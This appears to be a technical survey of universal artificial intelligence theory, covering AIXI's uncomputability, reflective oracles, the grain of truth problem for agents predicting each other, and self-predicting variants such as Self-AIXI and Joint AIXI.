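AIXI's forecast is a mixture of all the environments in its class. Even if the class admitted only environments whose probabilities a program can calculate to any precision, this forecast would not be computable. If it were, the class would also contain a program that always produces whichever outcome is less likely under the forecast, and AIXI could never learn to predict that program.

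Lower semicomputable environments avoid this problem. A program can list them all, and their weighted mixture is again lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter write this mixture as ξ (xi):

```
ξ(results given actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(results given actions)
```

The sum runs over every environment ν (nu) in the class, and w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. The mixture is also in the class. The program that always shows the less likely side no longer works, because it can only approximate the two probabilities from below and so can't always determine which is smaller.

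AIXI must make such comparisons whenever it chooses an action. So although its mixture is lower semicomputable, no algorithm can compute its behaviour, even with unlimited time.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter proved that no program can compute AIXI's behaviour, whichever universal machine we use to define it. In their proof, an environment pays nothing while the agent does what AIXI would do, and pays 1 in every round after the agent first does something else. The argument also works in matching pennies:

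1. Suppose a program could compute every move AIXI makes as the matcher.
2. We could then write an opponent that computes AIXI's next move and shows the other side. If the matcher ever departs from AIXI's choice, the opponent shows heads forever afterwards. This opponent is an ordinary program, so AIXI gives it some prior weight, say one millionth.
3. AIXI loses every round. Because the opponent is in its class, AIXI learns to expect this, and the average reward it expects eventually falls below one millionth.
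4. But AIXI could depart from its usual choice once and then show heads forever, which would win every remaining round against this opponent. The opponent's weight has not fallen, because it predicted every result correctly. So this plan is worth at least one millionth, even if it earns nothing in all other environments.
5. AIXI always chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, so it would switch to a better plan. This contradicts step 3.

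Leike and Hutter measured how uncomputable AIXI is using a hierarchy of oracles. Level 0 is an ordinary program, level 1 adds a halting oracle for ordinary programs, and so on. The table gives the level that is enough to find the best action, or an action plan whose expected reward is always within a small margin ε of the best.

| Agent | Best action | Within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that already knows its computable environment | Level 1 | Level 0 |
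| AIXI with a finite lifetime | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition | Level 2 | Level 1 |

Anything at level 1 is limit-computable, meaning a program can make guesses that converge to the right answer, although we never know how close they are. Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable in 2009, but he and Leike later found two obstacles.

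Ties are one reason an optimal policy is hard to compute. If two actions have exactly the same value, the order of a program's estimates may keep switching forever, so the program never settles on one action. An agent that accepts a loss of ε can ignore such small differences, which lowers the problem's level in the arithmetical hierarchy by one.

The other obstacle is that AIXI's original definition for an infinite future counted rewards only if the environment never ended. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further rewards. The original AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised definition fixes this mistake by counting every reward the agent receives, which also lowers the level by one.

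The levels in the table are upper bounds, and the known lower bounds for AIXI are weaker. But for some universal machines, even the ε-optimal versions of AIXI are not computable, and under the original definition for an infinite future, they are not limit-computable either.

### When two AIXIs play each other

Suppose the mismatcher in repeated matching pennies is also an AIXI. The first AIXI treats this opponent as part of its environment. If the second AIXI breaks ties by a fixed rule, it is deterministic. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that a deterministic environment in AIXI's class must be computable if it never stops responding. The proof in matching pennies also applies to the mismatcher, so the second AIXI is not computable and lies outside the first one's class. The first AIXI lies outside the second one's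 class for the same reason. The grain of truth problem therefore arises even though the class contains every computable opponent.

The class does contain imitations of AIXI, such as a program that spends a million steps approximating AIXI's choice before each move. An imitation may match the real opponent for many rounds, but none matches it after every possible history.

Suppose that both AIXIs care only about the current round. Each then wins any round in which it gives the other's actual move a probability above one half. They can't both win, so in every round at least one of them predicts badly, as in Foster and Young's games. Over an infinite game, at least one AIXI must predict badly infinitely often. Against a computable deterministic opponent, the probability it gives the actual move would approach 1.

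So in this game the usual convergence result fails for at least one of the two agents. But this doesn't prove that either plays badly. The payoffs in each round add up to 1, so they can't both average less than the equilibrium payoff of 0.5. If each wins half the rounds, both do as well as they would in equilibrium.

Two AIXIs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma might learn to predict each other's moves correctly, although neither has a hypothesis that describes the other completely. Suppose their priors lead both to defect from the start. Each then sees only defections, which fit the short program "always defect", and soon predicts that the other will keep defecting. Each might still be wrong about how the other would respond to cooperation.

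If their priors instead lead both to cooperate for the first hundred rounds, an unconditional cooperator, tit for tat and a grim-trigger strategy all fit these moves equally well. If the first AIXI gives most weight to unconditional cooperation, it defects to get 3 instead of 2. The second AIXI's response depends on its own prior and plans, and no theorem guarantees that the first will learn to predict it.

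AIXI is not computable, so results about learning computable environments don't cover an environment that contains another AIXI. Leike and Hutter's result does not imply that AIXI must predict or play badly there. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) lists as an open question what happens when several AIXIs interact.

AIXI can also play badly against an opponent that is in its class. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat. AIXI assigns a 40% probability to this hypothesis and 60% to a second one, that the opponent behaves like tit for tat until AIXI first cooperates, after which AIXI gets 0 forever. Constant defection earns 1 per round in the long run under both hypotheses. Constant cooperation would earn 2 under the first and 0 under the second, or 0.8 on average, so a patient AIXI always defects. Both hypotheses correctly predict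 the results of constant defection, so their probabilities never change, and AIXI never discovers that it could have earned 2.

This kind of failure is possible because the convergence result for AIXI covers only the actions it takes. Leike calls priors that cause it "dogmatic" in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) discusses choices that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

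### A version with a time limit

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI designed to do at least as well as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per round. AIXItl considers programs within these limits, each of which outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. It keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward, then follows whichever gives the highest estimate.

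AIXItl runs about 2ˡ programs, so it needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps per round. With t = 1,000 and l = 20, this is about a billion steps, not counting the search for proofs before the first round. If a second AIXItl has the same limits, none of the programs the first one considers can predict the second by running it, because each program has only 1,000 steps per round.

Raising the limits doesn't let two AIXItl agents simulate each other. If the first allowed its programs a billion steps each, those programs could include ones that run the second. But the first would then need about a million times as long per round as the second, so the second could not run it in return. Two players with fixed step budgets faced the same problem. A program might still predict an AIXItl without running it in full, but such a shortcut is not guaranteed to exist.

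Hutter recognised this limit in his first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He wrote that the ideal agent would be at least as intelligent as every agent with the same time limit. He suspected that no such agent exists, and accepted the extra factor of 2ˡ in computation time.

### Predictors that have read AIXI's code

AIXI has another limitation that more computing power would not remove, because it comes from Hutter's model of the agent and its environment as two separate machines. One tape carries the agent's actions to the environment, and another carries observations and rewards back. Each machine also has a private tape that the other can't read. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player.

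The programs in AIXI's formula receive its actions but not its definition, whereas the players in a program game receive each other's text. One of these programs could contain a copy of AIXI's definition, but the formula treats AIXI's actions as free inputs, unconnected to that copy. So AIXI has no direct way to represent that an opponent knows how AIXI makes decisions.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that a model with separate agent and environment can't properly express Newcomb's problem. Such a model needs a probability for each result given each action, and it is unclear which probability to use. Let s be the hidden state of box B, either full or empty. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the box, so it uses P(s | a), the probability of the state given the action. Causal decision theory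 uses P(s), because the choice can't affect what is already in the box.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent initially thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty. The two theories then expect the following amounts:

| | Evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Everitt and colleagues replaced the two separate machines with a model in which the hidden state can influence both the agent's actions and what it observes. They then extended evidential and causal decision theory to sequences of choices. Causal decision theory has only one natural extension, but evidential decision theory has two. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about what it will see next, while a policy-evidential agent also uses its plan for all later rounds.

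They don't conclude that evidential reasoning is better. In another of their examples, a parasite makes people fond of cats, so petting a kitten is a sign of infection. An evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten, although refusing doesn't prevent the infection.

A defender of AIXI could reply that AIXI doesn't need to understand the predictor if it can learn the results of its own actions. Its hypothesis class contains a simple program that reads AIXI's action and then pays $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. The program gets the order of events wrong, but its payoffs are correct if the predictor never makes a mistake. Suppose AIXI plays 20 times and switches between the two choices in no simple pattern. A program that fills the boxes without reading the actions would need about 20 extra bits to store the contents, which makes its weight about a million times smaller. AIXI would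 then take one box, because it would expect to get $1,000,000 by doing so.

This reply depends on AIXI having tried both choices. If it has always taken both boxes and received $1,000, the hypothesis that box B is always empty fits its experience just as well. If it plays only once, it has no experience of the predictor, and its choice depends on its prior.

Experience also helps less if the boxes are transparent. AIXI then observes the contents before it acts, and no environment in its class lets an observation depend on a later action. When AIXI sees that box B is full, it takes both boxes unless it expects this to reduce its reward in later rounds. A predictor that foresees this leaves box B empty. AIXI can learn that the box is usually empty, but it can't represent that the box is empty because of what AIXI would do if it were full. The theories of Everitt and colleagues don't solve this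 version either, because once an agent has seen the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them.

Some opponents respond to a program's text and not to its actions. The self-recognising program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against AIXItl in every round. AIXItl can learn this and defect too, which is its best available response. A programmer who knew the opponent in advance could earn 2 per round by submitting a copy of it, but AIXItl has no action that changes its own text.

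## Reflective oracles: an oracle that answers questions about its own users

Two AIXIs cannot represent each other because each is more powerful than every environment it considers. Giving them a stronger oracle doesn't help, because they would then need an even stronger one to predict each other. Demski and Garrabrant describe reflective oracles as ending this regress by having a single oracle answer questions about the programs that call it. It avoids contradictions by answering some of those questions at random.

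### The question and the permitted answers

The programs in this section can flip coins and call the oracle. To make a call, a program submits the text of a machine M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. The oracle then answers one question: does M, using this same oracle, output heads with probability above p? If M always halts with heads or tails, Fallenstein and colleagues require these answers:

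| Probability that M outputs heads | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above p | Yes, for certain |
| Below p | No, for certain |
| Exactly p | Yes or no, at random with any probability |

Random answers are independent, so two calls with the same question can get different replies.

Some machines may never halt. Suppose M outputs heads with probability 0.3, outputs tails with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must then answer yes if p is below 0.3 and no if p is above 0.5. Between these values it may give either answer, because the remaining 0.2 could count as heads or tails. Leike and colleagues let the oracle randomise anywhere in this range. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter rule that gives the oracle a single cutoff for each machine, such as 0.42. The oracle answers yes below the cutoff and no above it, and may randomise only at the cutoff. In effect, it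 treats M as a machine that always halts and outputs heads with probability 0.42.

A program can find the cutoff by repeated halving. It first queries the oracle on whether the probability is above 1/2, then on whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the range to a width of 1/1024. The program never runs M, so it doesn't matter whether M would loop.

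### A machine that does the opposite

Diagonalisation defeated the earlier oracles, so the obvious test is a machine that queries the oracle about itself and does the reverse:

```
def contrary():
    if oracle(contrary, 0.5) == "yes":
        return "tails"
    return "heads"
```

Let h be the probability that `contrary` returns heads.

- If h is above 0.5, the oracle must answer yes. `contrary` then always returns tails, so h is 0, a contradiction.
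- If h is below 0.5, the oracle must answer no. `contrary` then always returns heads, so h is 1, another contradiction.
- If h is exactly 0.5, the oracle may randomise. By answering yes half the time, it keeps h at 0.5.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes to this question with probability one half. The oracle only has to compare a probability with a threshold. If it had to state the machine's output, either answer would be wrong.

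The oracle's random answers are sometimes biased. Suppose a machine asks the oracle the same question about itself twice and returns heads only if both answers are no. Its probability of heads must again be 0.5, so the oracle has to answer no with probability of about 0.71, the square root of one half.

For a machine that returns heads when the answer is yes and tails otherwise, h can consistently be 0, 0.5 or 1. So there are many reflective oracles, and they can differ on the same machine.

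### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to be consistent for every machine at once, including machines that query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible with a fixed-point argument like Nash's. Begin with any two lists. One gives, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers yes. The other gives, for every machine, an estimate of the probability that it outputs heads. A machine that is partway through its calculation counts as a separate machine with its own estimate. Now revise both lists:

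1. For each query, compare the estimate for M with p. If the estimate is higher, the new answer is yes, and if it is lower, the new answer is no. If they are equal, any probability of yes is allowed.
2. For each machine, look one step ahead. If it halts with heads, the new estimate is 1, and if it halts with tails, 0. If it takes an ordinary step, copy the estimate for the machine it turns into. If it flips a coin or calls the oracle, average the estimates for the two machines it might turn into, weighted by their probabilities.

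A fixed point is a pair of lists that is one of its own permitted revisions. At a fixed point, following M for any number of steps shows that M's estimate is at least the probability that M outputs heads in that time, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs tails in that time. The first list therefore describes a reflective oracle. A machine that loops forever only passes its estimate from step to step, so many estimates are consistent and the oracle has some freedom over such machines.

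The conditions for Kakutani's theorem hold for much the same reasons as in Nash's proof. A permitted revision always exists, a tie permits every mixture, and the graph of permitted revisions contains all its limit points. Because there are infinitely many queries, the proof needs Ky Fan's 1952 infinite-dimensional version of the theorem.

For some finite sets of queries, Nash's theorem is enough. Suppose there are n queries, and the machines in them call the oracle only about queries in the set, at most B times each. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n × (2B + 1) players whose equilibria supply the oracle's answers. For `contrary`, the game has three players. The first player's mixed strategy is the oracle's probability of answering yes. The second copies this probability to provide a separate random draw, and the third keeps the copy accurate by playing a variant of matching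 pennies against the second.

### How an agent chooses with one query

An agent could estimate the expected payoff of each action by running the whole game many times. But the game includes the other players, who might be running it too. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this by turning the comparison into a single query. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the matcher in matching pennies can use these two programs:

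```
def compare_for_matcher():
    reply = mismatcher()
    gain = payoff("heads", reply) - payoff("tails", reply)
    return heads_with_probability((gain + 1) / 2)

def matcher():
    if oracle(compare_for_matcher, 0.5) == "yes":
        return "heads"
    return "tails"
```

`compare_for_matcher` returns heads with probability above one half exactly when heads has the higher expected payoff. `matcher` submits the text of `compare_for_matcher` to the oracle but doesn't run it. The mismatcher has a similar pair of programs. Each player therefore halts after one oracle call, and other programs can safely run it. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on.

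The oracle's rules now match the definition of a best response. The agent shows heads for certain if heads is better, and tails for certain if tails is better. If they tie, it may use any mixture. When all the players choose this way using the same reflective oracle, each plays a best response to the others, so together they play a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has to list the players separately, as game theorists normally do, because each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of a program that describes its environment.

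In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents defect even against exact copies of themselves. Dividing the payoffs by 3 puts them between 0 and 1, and defecting then yields 1/3 more than cooperating, whichever move the other player makes. The comparison machine outputs defection with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3, so the oracle's answer is to defect. The agents use causal decision theory, which holds the other player's move fixed while comparing actions, so they don't cooperate as two FairBots do, even though they predict each other correctly.

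### Matching pennies with a reflective oracle

Let m be the probability that the matcher shows heads, and n the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher expects a payoff of n from heads and 1 − n from tails, so `compare_for_matcher` returns heads with probability (n − (1 − n) + 1)/2, which equals n. The mismatcher expects 1 − m from heads and m from tails, so its comparison machine returns heads with probability 1 − m. The matcher therefore asks the oracle whether n is above one half, and the mismatcher asks whether 1 − m is above one half.

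| Suppose n is | Then m is | Which makes n |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1 | 0, a contradiction |
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 1, a contradiction |
| Exactly 0.5 | Any value, as far as the matcher's query is concerned | 0 if m is above 0.5, 1 if m is below 0.5, and free if m is 0.5 |

The only consistent solution is m = n = 0.5, so the oracle must answer each player's query yes half the time.

The same programs work with uneven stakes. If the matcher gets only 0.5 for matching on tails, it is indifferent when n, the probability that the mismatcher shows heads, satisfies n = 0.5 × (1 − n), so the mismatcher must show heads a third of the time. Neither program contains the number 1/3, but it is the only value that lets the oracle answer consistently.

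Both players know each other's programs and exact probabilities, but neither can predict the other's actual move. If Holmes's program calculated its random draw itself, Moriarty could reproduce it. Instead, the oracle makes the draw when Holmes's program calls it, and Moriarty's simulation of that call gets an independent draw. Moriarty can therefore learn only how likely Holmes is to choose Dover.

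### Reflective Solomonoff induction

So far the players have known each other's programs. AIXI instead has to learn about its environment by Solomonoff induction, which needs a halting oracle. In a second 2015 paper, on reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI, Fallenstein and colleagues let the predictor and all its hypotheses call the same reflective oracle. Each hypothesis is a machine that reads the sequence so far and returns the next symbol.

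The predictor replaces every such machine M with a version that halts with probability 1:

1. Set p to 0.5 and query whether M returns heads with probability above p.
2. Flip a coin. If it lands heads, stop, returning heads if the oracle answered yes and tails if it answered no.
3. If the coin lands tails, raise p after a yes or lower it after a no, by 0.25 the first time and half as much each time after that. Then query again.

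This takes two queries on average. Suppose the oracle's cutoff for M is 0.7. The answers for p = 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875 are yes, no, yes and yes, and the procedure stops at these queries with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. So it returns heads with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875 within four queries, and later queries bring the total to 0.7.

To make a prediction, the predictor picks one of these machines at random according to their prior weights. It keeps the machine with the same probability that the machine would have produced the sequence so far, and otherwise picks again. If two equally weighted machines give the past sequence probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the predictor uses the first machine four times as often as the second, as Bayes' rule requires.

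Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these predictions converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute. One such environment always produces whichever of two symbols the predictor gives the lower probability, so an ordinary predictor would be badly wrong in every round. The reflective predictor gives each symbol a probability of one half. Neither symbol is then less likely, so the environment chooses at random and the prediction is correct.

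### Reflective AIXI and the grain of truth problem

Reflective AIXI adds actions and rewards to this predictor. In 2016, Leike and colleagues used it to answer the grain of truth problem with a class of environments that contains agents planning optimally against the whole class:

1. Fix one reflective oracle and list all probabilistic machines that can call it. If a machine might not halt, the oracle supplies the missing probabilities.
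2. Give every machine on the list a positive weight and mix their predictions. A machine with the same oracle can produce this mixture, so the mixture is on the list too.
3. Calculate the expected reward of each action against the mixture. The agent discounts future rewards, so very distant rounds make little difference, and a machine with the oracle can calculate these values to any desired precision.
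4. Choose between the actions with one query that compares their values. The resulting agent is also a machine with the oracle, so an environment that contains it is on the list.

Any two such agents therefore assign each other positive probability. Exact ties make ordinary AIXI harder to compute, but they are harmless in step 4 because either answer from the oracle leads to an optimal action.

To update on past events, an agent divides by the probability that the mixture in step 2 gave them. A program that can approximate this probability only from below can't approximate the result of the division from below. The machine that produces the mixture therefore uses its own code to query the oracle about the probability that its completed version gave to the shorter history. This avoids a loop because the machine never runs itself.

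The class contains every computable strategy as well as these planners, so it includes tit for tat, which was enough to break the class of grim-trigger strategies.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the 2016 paper, credit that paper with the first solution. But they say it did not correctly formulate or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known repeated game. The paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately, but did not prove this or construct the class of strategies the theorem needs. Wyeth and colleagues constructed this class and found a single strategy in it that can serve as each player's belief about an unknown opponent. They also corrected the claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. A player only needs to give positive probability to what the others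 actually do.

They also extended the definition of the oracle to more than two actions. If the oracle chose the cutoff for each action separately, it could treat a rock-paper-scissors machine that never halts as playing each of the three moves with probability 0.9. The new definition requires the cutoffs for the three moves to add up to 1.

### Convergence in known and unknown games

Learning leads to equilibrium under different conditions depending on whether the players know the game:

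| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| What a player knows | Its own payoffs and everyone's past moves | Its own past actions, observations and rewards |
| How it chooses | Best response to its beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| Games covered | A computable game, repeated forever | Any computable game that goes on forever, repeated or not |
| Result | With probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium | The probability that a player's strategy is nearly a best response approaches 1 |

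The theorem for known games uses Kalai and Lehrer's result, which applies because the new class supplies the grain of truth it requires. In repeated matching pennies, sufficiently impatient players end up showing heads about half the time without being instructed to randomise, and they can predict each other's moves correctly only about half the time.

Bayesian players can fail when they don't know the game, even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players don't know that they are playing matching pennies, or that they have an opponent. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by changing its strategy. But each has a dogmatic prior, which assigns high probability to environments where any departure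 from its current strategy ends all future reward. Both win often enough that departing seems too risky, so neither learns that the rewards would continue.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, makes players explore. The player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Eventually the mismatcher would draw an environment in which it should show tails, show tails, and find that nothing terrible happens. Wyeth and colleagues add that the weights in the player's prior must sum to exactly 1, because otherwise the draw might never finish.

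The guarantee for unknown games is weaker in two ways. It covers only the probability of a good strategy in each late round, so occasional lapses may continue forever. The standard for a player is also only the best it can still do from its current position. If exploration led a player into an environment that really did give no reward forever, the player would count as playing optimally from then on, because no action could get it any reward.

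### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

Nachbar's theorem requires that for every strategy that randomises, the same set contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomising one might make. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition purity and show that their class violates it. An example is a strategy for matching pennies that uses a numbered list of all the machines with the oracle. In round t, it asks the oracle whether machine t would show heads with probability above one half after the moves so far, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no.

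If machine t is deterministic, this strategy is certain to differ from it in round t. So every deterministic machine makes at least one move that the strategy would never make, and none satisfies the purity condition. The strategy is itself machine k for some k, so in round k it does the opposite of what the oracle answers about it and, like `contrary`, must randomise.

Without purity, Nachbar's proof rules out only deterministic best responses. Every environment in the class has an optimal deterministic strategy, but Leike and colleagues note that such strategies are typically outside the class, because even a machine with the oracle can't compute them. The class does contain optimal strategies that let the oracle break ties at random.

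Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. It relies on payoffs drawn from a continuous range, which almost never produce exact ties. Their theorem still holds for such payoffs, because the reflective class contains only as many strategies as there are programs and can't cover every payoff in the range. But if the matcher's payoff for matching on heads is a computable number such as 1.01, the oracle can produce an exact tie. The matcher's beliefs include machines that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle sets their missing probabilities. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this lets the oracle shift the beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value.

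### Why a halting oracle is strong enough

The existence proof doesn't provide a way to calculate a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues found a search that converges to one:

1. List all possible queries. At stage k, consider ways of answering the first k queries, with each probability of yes rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. Run the machines in those queries for k steps, and discard any set of answers that already breaks a rule.
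3. Extend a surviving set to stage k + 1, changing the earlier answers by at most half of 2⁻ᵏ. If no extension survives, go back and try a different set.

Because a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of extensions continues forever. Each stage has only finitely many possible sets, so the search returns to it only finitely many times. The answers therefore converge, and their limit is a reflective oracle. We can't be sure at any stage that the search won't go back again, so the oracle is limit-computable but not computable.

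Agents that use this oracle are limit-computable too, including Thompson samplers that converge to equilibrium in unknown games. Leike and Hutter had proved that ordinary AIXI, as originally defined for an infinite future, is not limit-computable.

A machine with a halting oracle can calculate anything limit-computable to any desired precision, including this reflective oracle. But a machine with a reflective oracle cannot, in general, determine whether programs halt. Suppose some machine could use any reflective oracle to do so with better than even odds. Querying the oracle about this machine at p = 0.5 would then give a definite answer, so we would have a deterministic halting oracle. We could use it to build a new machine that calculates how the limit-computable reflective oracle answers a question about that new machine, then does the opposite. Because the new machine would be deterministic,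 the reflective oracle would have to answer correctly about it, but the machine's behavior would make either answer wrong.

Two players with halting oracles cannot predict each other by querying the oracle about each other's programs, because it gives no reliable answers about programs that use it. But a halting oracle is strong enough to compute a reflective oracle, which lets the players predict each other by giving them both the same consistent answer. They could therefore reach an equilibrium if both ran the same search for a reflective oracle and drew its random answers with their own coins. Above all, they need to agree on one consistent solution, and extra computing power does not provide that agreement by itself.

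Some reflective oracles are much harder to calculate. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle may give any answer about a machine that never halts. Its answers about such a machine on inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on could therefore encode any sequence, even the solutions to the halting problem.

### Whether all players can share one oracle

An oracle is reflective only about machines that use it. Suppose two players in the penny game both want to match, but one has an oracle that leads both players to show heads, and the other has one that leads both to show tails. Each oracle is right about how two players who both use it would behave, but these two fail to match and get 0. In a single round of matching pennies, different oracles wouldn't cause a problem, because the equilibrium is unique and every reflective oracle has each player show heads with probability one half.

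Players who learn could also lose their grain of truth, because a strategy that depends on one oracle may be outside the class of strategies defined by another. Every class still contains all computable strategies, so a player might learn a simple pattern such as "always tails", but the convergence theorems no longer guarantee that it will.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. They also note that an agent can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment, and that the convergence results should still hold if the real environment never calls an oracle.

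Another defence uses the search for a limit-computable oracle. If two designers agreed on the same list of queries and rule for choosing among the surviving answers, their agents would approach the same oracle. However, this requires the designers to coordinate before the agents meet. I think this is the most serious objection, since the agents' beliefs about each other are consistent only because something outside them fixed a common solution.

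### Who chooses the equilibrium

Even a shared oracle does not explain why the players reach one equilibrium instead of another. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that every equilibrium has a reflective oracle that leads to it, so whoever supplies the oracle chooses the equilibrium. The choice is as arbitrary as Rubinstein's default actions, although the oracle guarantees that the outcome is an equilibrium.

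*Cooperative Oracles Introduction*, which describes joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposes that the oracle choose a Pareto optimum from the consistent outcomes, meaning one where no party can do better without another doing worse. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma each use the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability is consistent, and the oracle would select mutual cooperation.

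Counting every machine's preferences would make this rule useless, because for each machine with a given preference, another has the opposite one. The proposal therefore counts only machines that the calculation refers to, so a third party that prefers mutual defection has no influence. The post describes its own definition of dependence between machines as clumsy. The rule also can't change what a program does. Two causal best responders still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, since mutual defection is their only consistent outcome.

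### Weak agents that can read strong ones

Given only a machine's text, a program can use ten queries to estimate to within 1/1024 the probability that the machine outputs heads, whether the machine would run for a second or a billion years. Extra time therefore gives no advantage in prediction among agents that call the oracle. In Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" problem, for example, a strong agent faces a predictor too weak to simulate it. Giving both sides the oracle would remove that difference in predictive ability.

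Demski and Garrabrant think reflective oracles have a major limitation, because agents that use one know all the consequences of their beliefs. In their slides on reflective AIXI, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will have to predict each other while uncertain about mathematical facts. They present the theory as a step towards understanding very intelligent systems that reason about their equals, and it suits that case best. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant that answers questions only about machines with short enough running times.

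Reflective AIXI also keeps AIXI's separation between agent and environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits it with solving the general grain of truth problem for "decoupled" agents, which do not consider themselves part of their environment. Such an agent can represent an opponent as powerful as itself, but it still treats its own actions as free inputs. It therefore has the same difficulty with the transparent Newcomb's problem as ordinary AIXI.

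## Universal agents that also predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI treats its own actions as free inputs, but its opponents choose their moves based on how they expect it to act. To predict them, an agent therefore needs some idea of how its behavior looks to them, which a model of itself can provide. A self-model can also help the agent predict others who resemble it, since similar agents tend to act alike in similar situations.

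An agent may also need a self-model because its actions don't always go as planned. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions but never predicts them, so in the robot's place it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicted its own actions could learn that it misbehaves there.

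### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps two mixtures. One covers possible environments, and the agent updates it on observations and rewards. The other covers policies the agent might be following, and the agent updates it on its own past actions. In each round, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward from each available action if the policy mixture chooses all its later actions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

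Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead, whereas AIXI plans its whole future. But Self-AIXI's planning can deepen with experience. Once it has learned that it picks the best action in each round, its predictions of its own behaviour include one step of planning. Choosing the best action given those predictions then amounts to two steps of planning, and so on.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI, but their proof assumes that the policy mixture gives positive probability to the policy Self-AIXI follows. This is the grain of truth problem again, applied to the agent itself. They gave no example of a mixture that meets the condition, but Wyeth and colleagues supplied one in 2025 using reflective oracles. A machine with such an oracle can carry out Self-AIXI's policy, so the policy belongs to the class the agent considers.

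The proof also assumes, roughly, that Self-AIXI does not misjudge its future behaviour much more after an unusual action than after a normal one. Wyeth objects that this nearly assumes the conclusion, and gives the example of an agent that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump in and swim. A Self-AIXI that thinks it would sink with probability 60% expects only 0.4 from jumping, so it stays. If it jumped, it would swim, because swimming is then the better action, but it never jumps and so never corrects its prediction.

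Catt and colleagues conjectured that every reasonable hypothesis class satisfies this second assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, disproves the conjecture. For some universal machines, an agent that has a Solomonoff prior and plans any fixed number of steps ahead can fail to approach the best policy, even if its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Reflective oracles therefore close only one of the two gaps in the original proof.

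### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI updates its two mixtures separately, so it learns nothing about its environment from its own actions, even if the environment contains a copy of it. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analysed in 2025, uses a single Solomonoff mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and observations. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted that action, then uses the new weights to predict what it will observe. Its own cooperation can therefore be evidence that its opponent will cooperate.

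Joint AIXI is not computable, so no program in its mixture produces joint AIXI's actions. Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about these actions, so they studied the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. They considered an environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Although a person would notice this rule almost at once, for some sequences of actions the mixture never reliably assigns high probability to the correct next reward. A program's weight depends on how well it predicted the actions as well as the rewards, so programs with the right rule can lose weight because they predicted the actions badly. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because it takes the actions as given.

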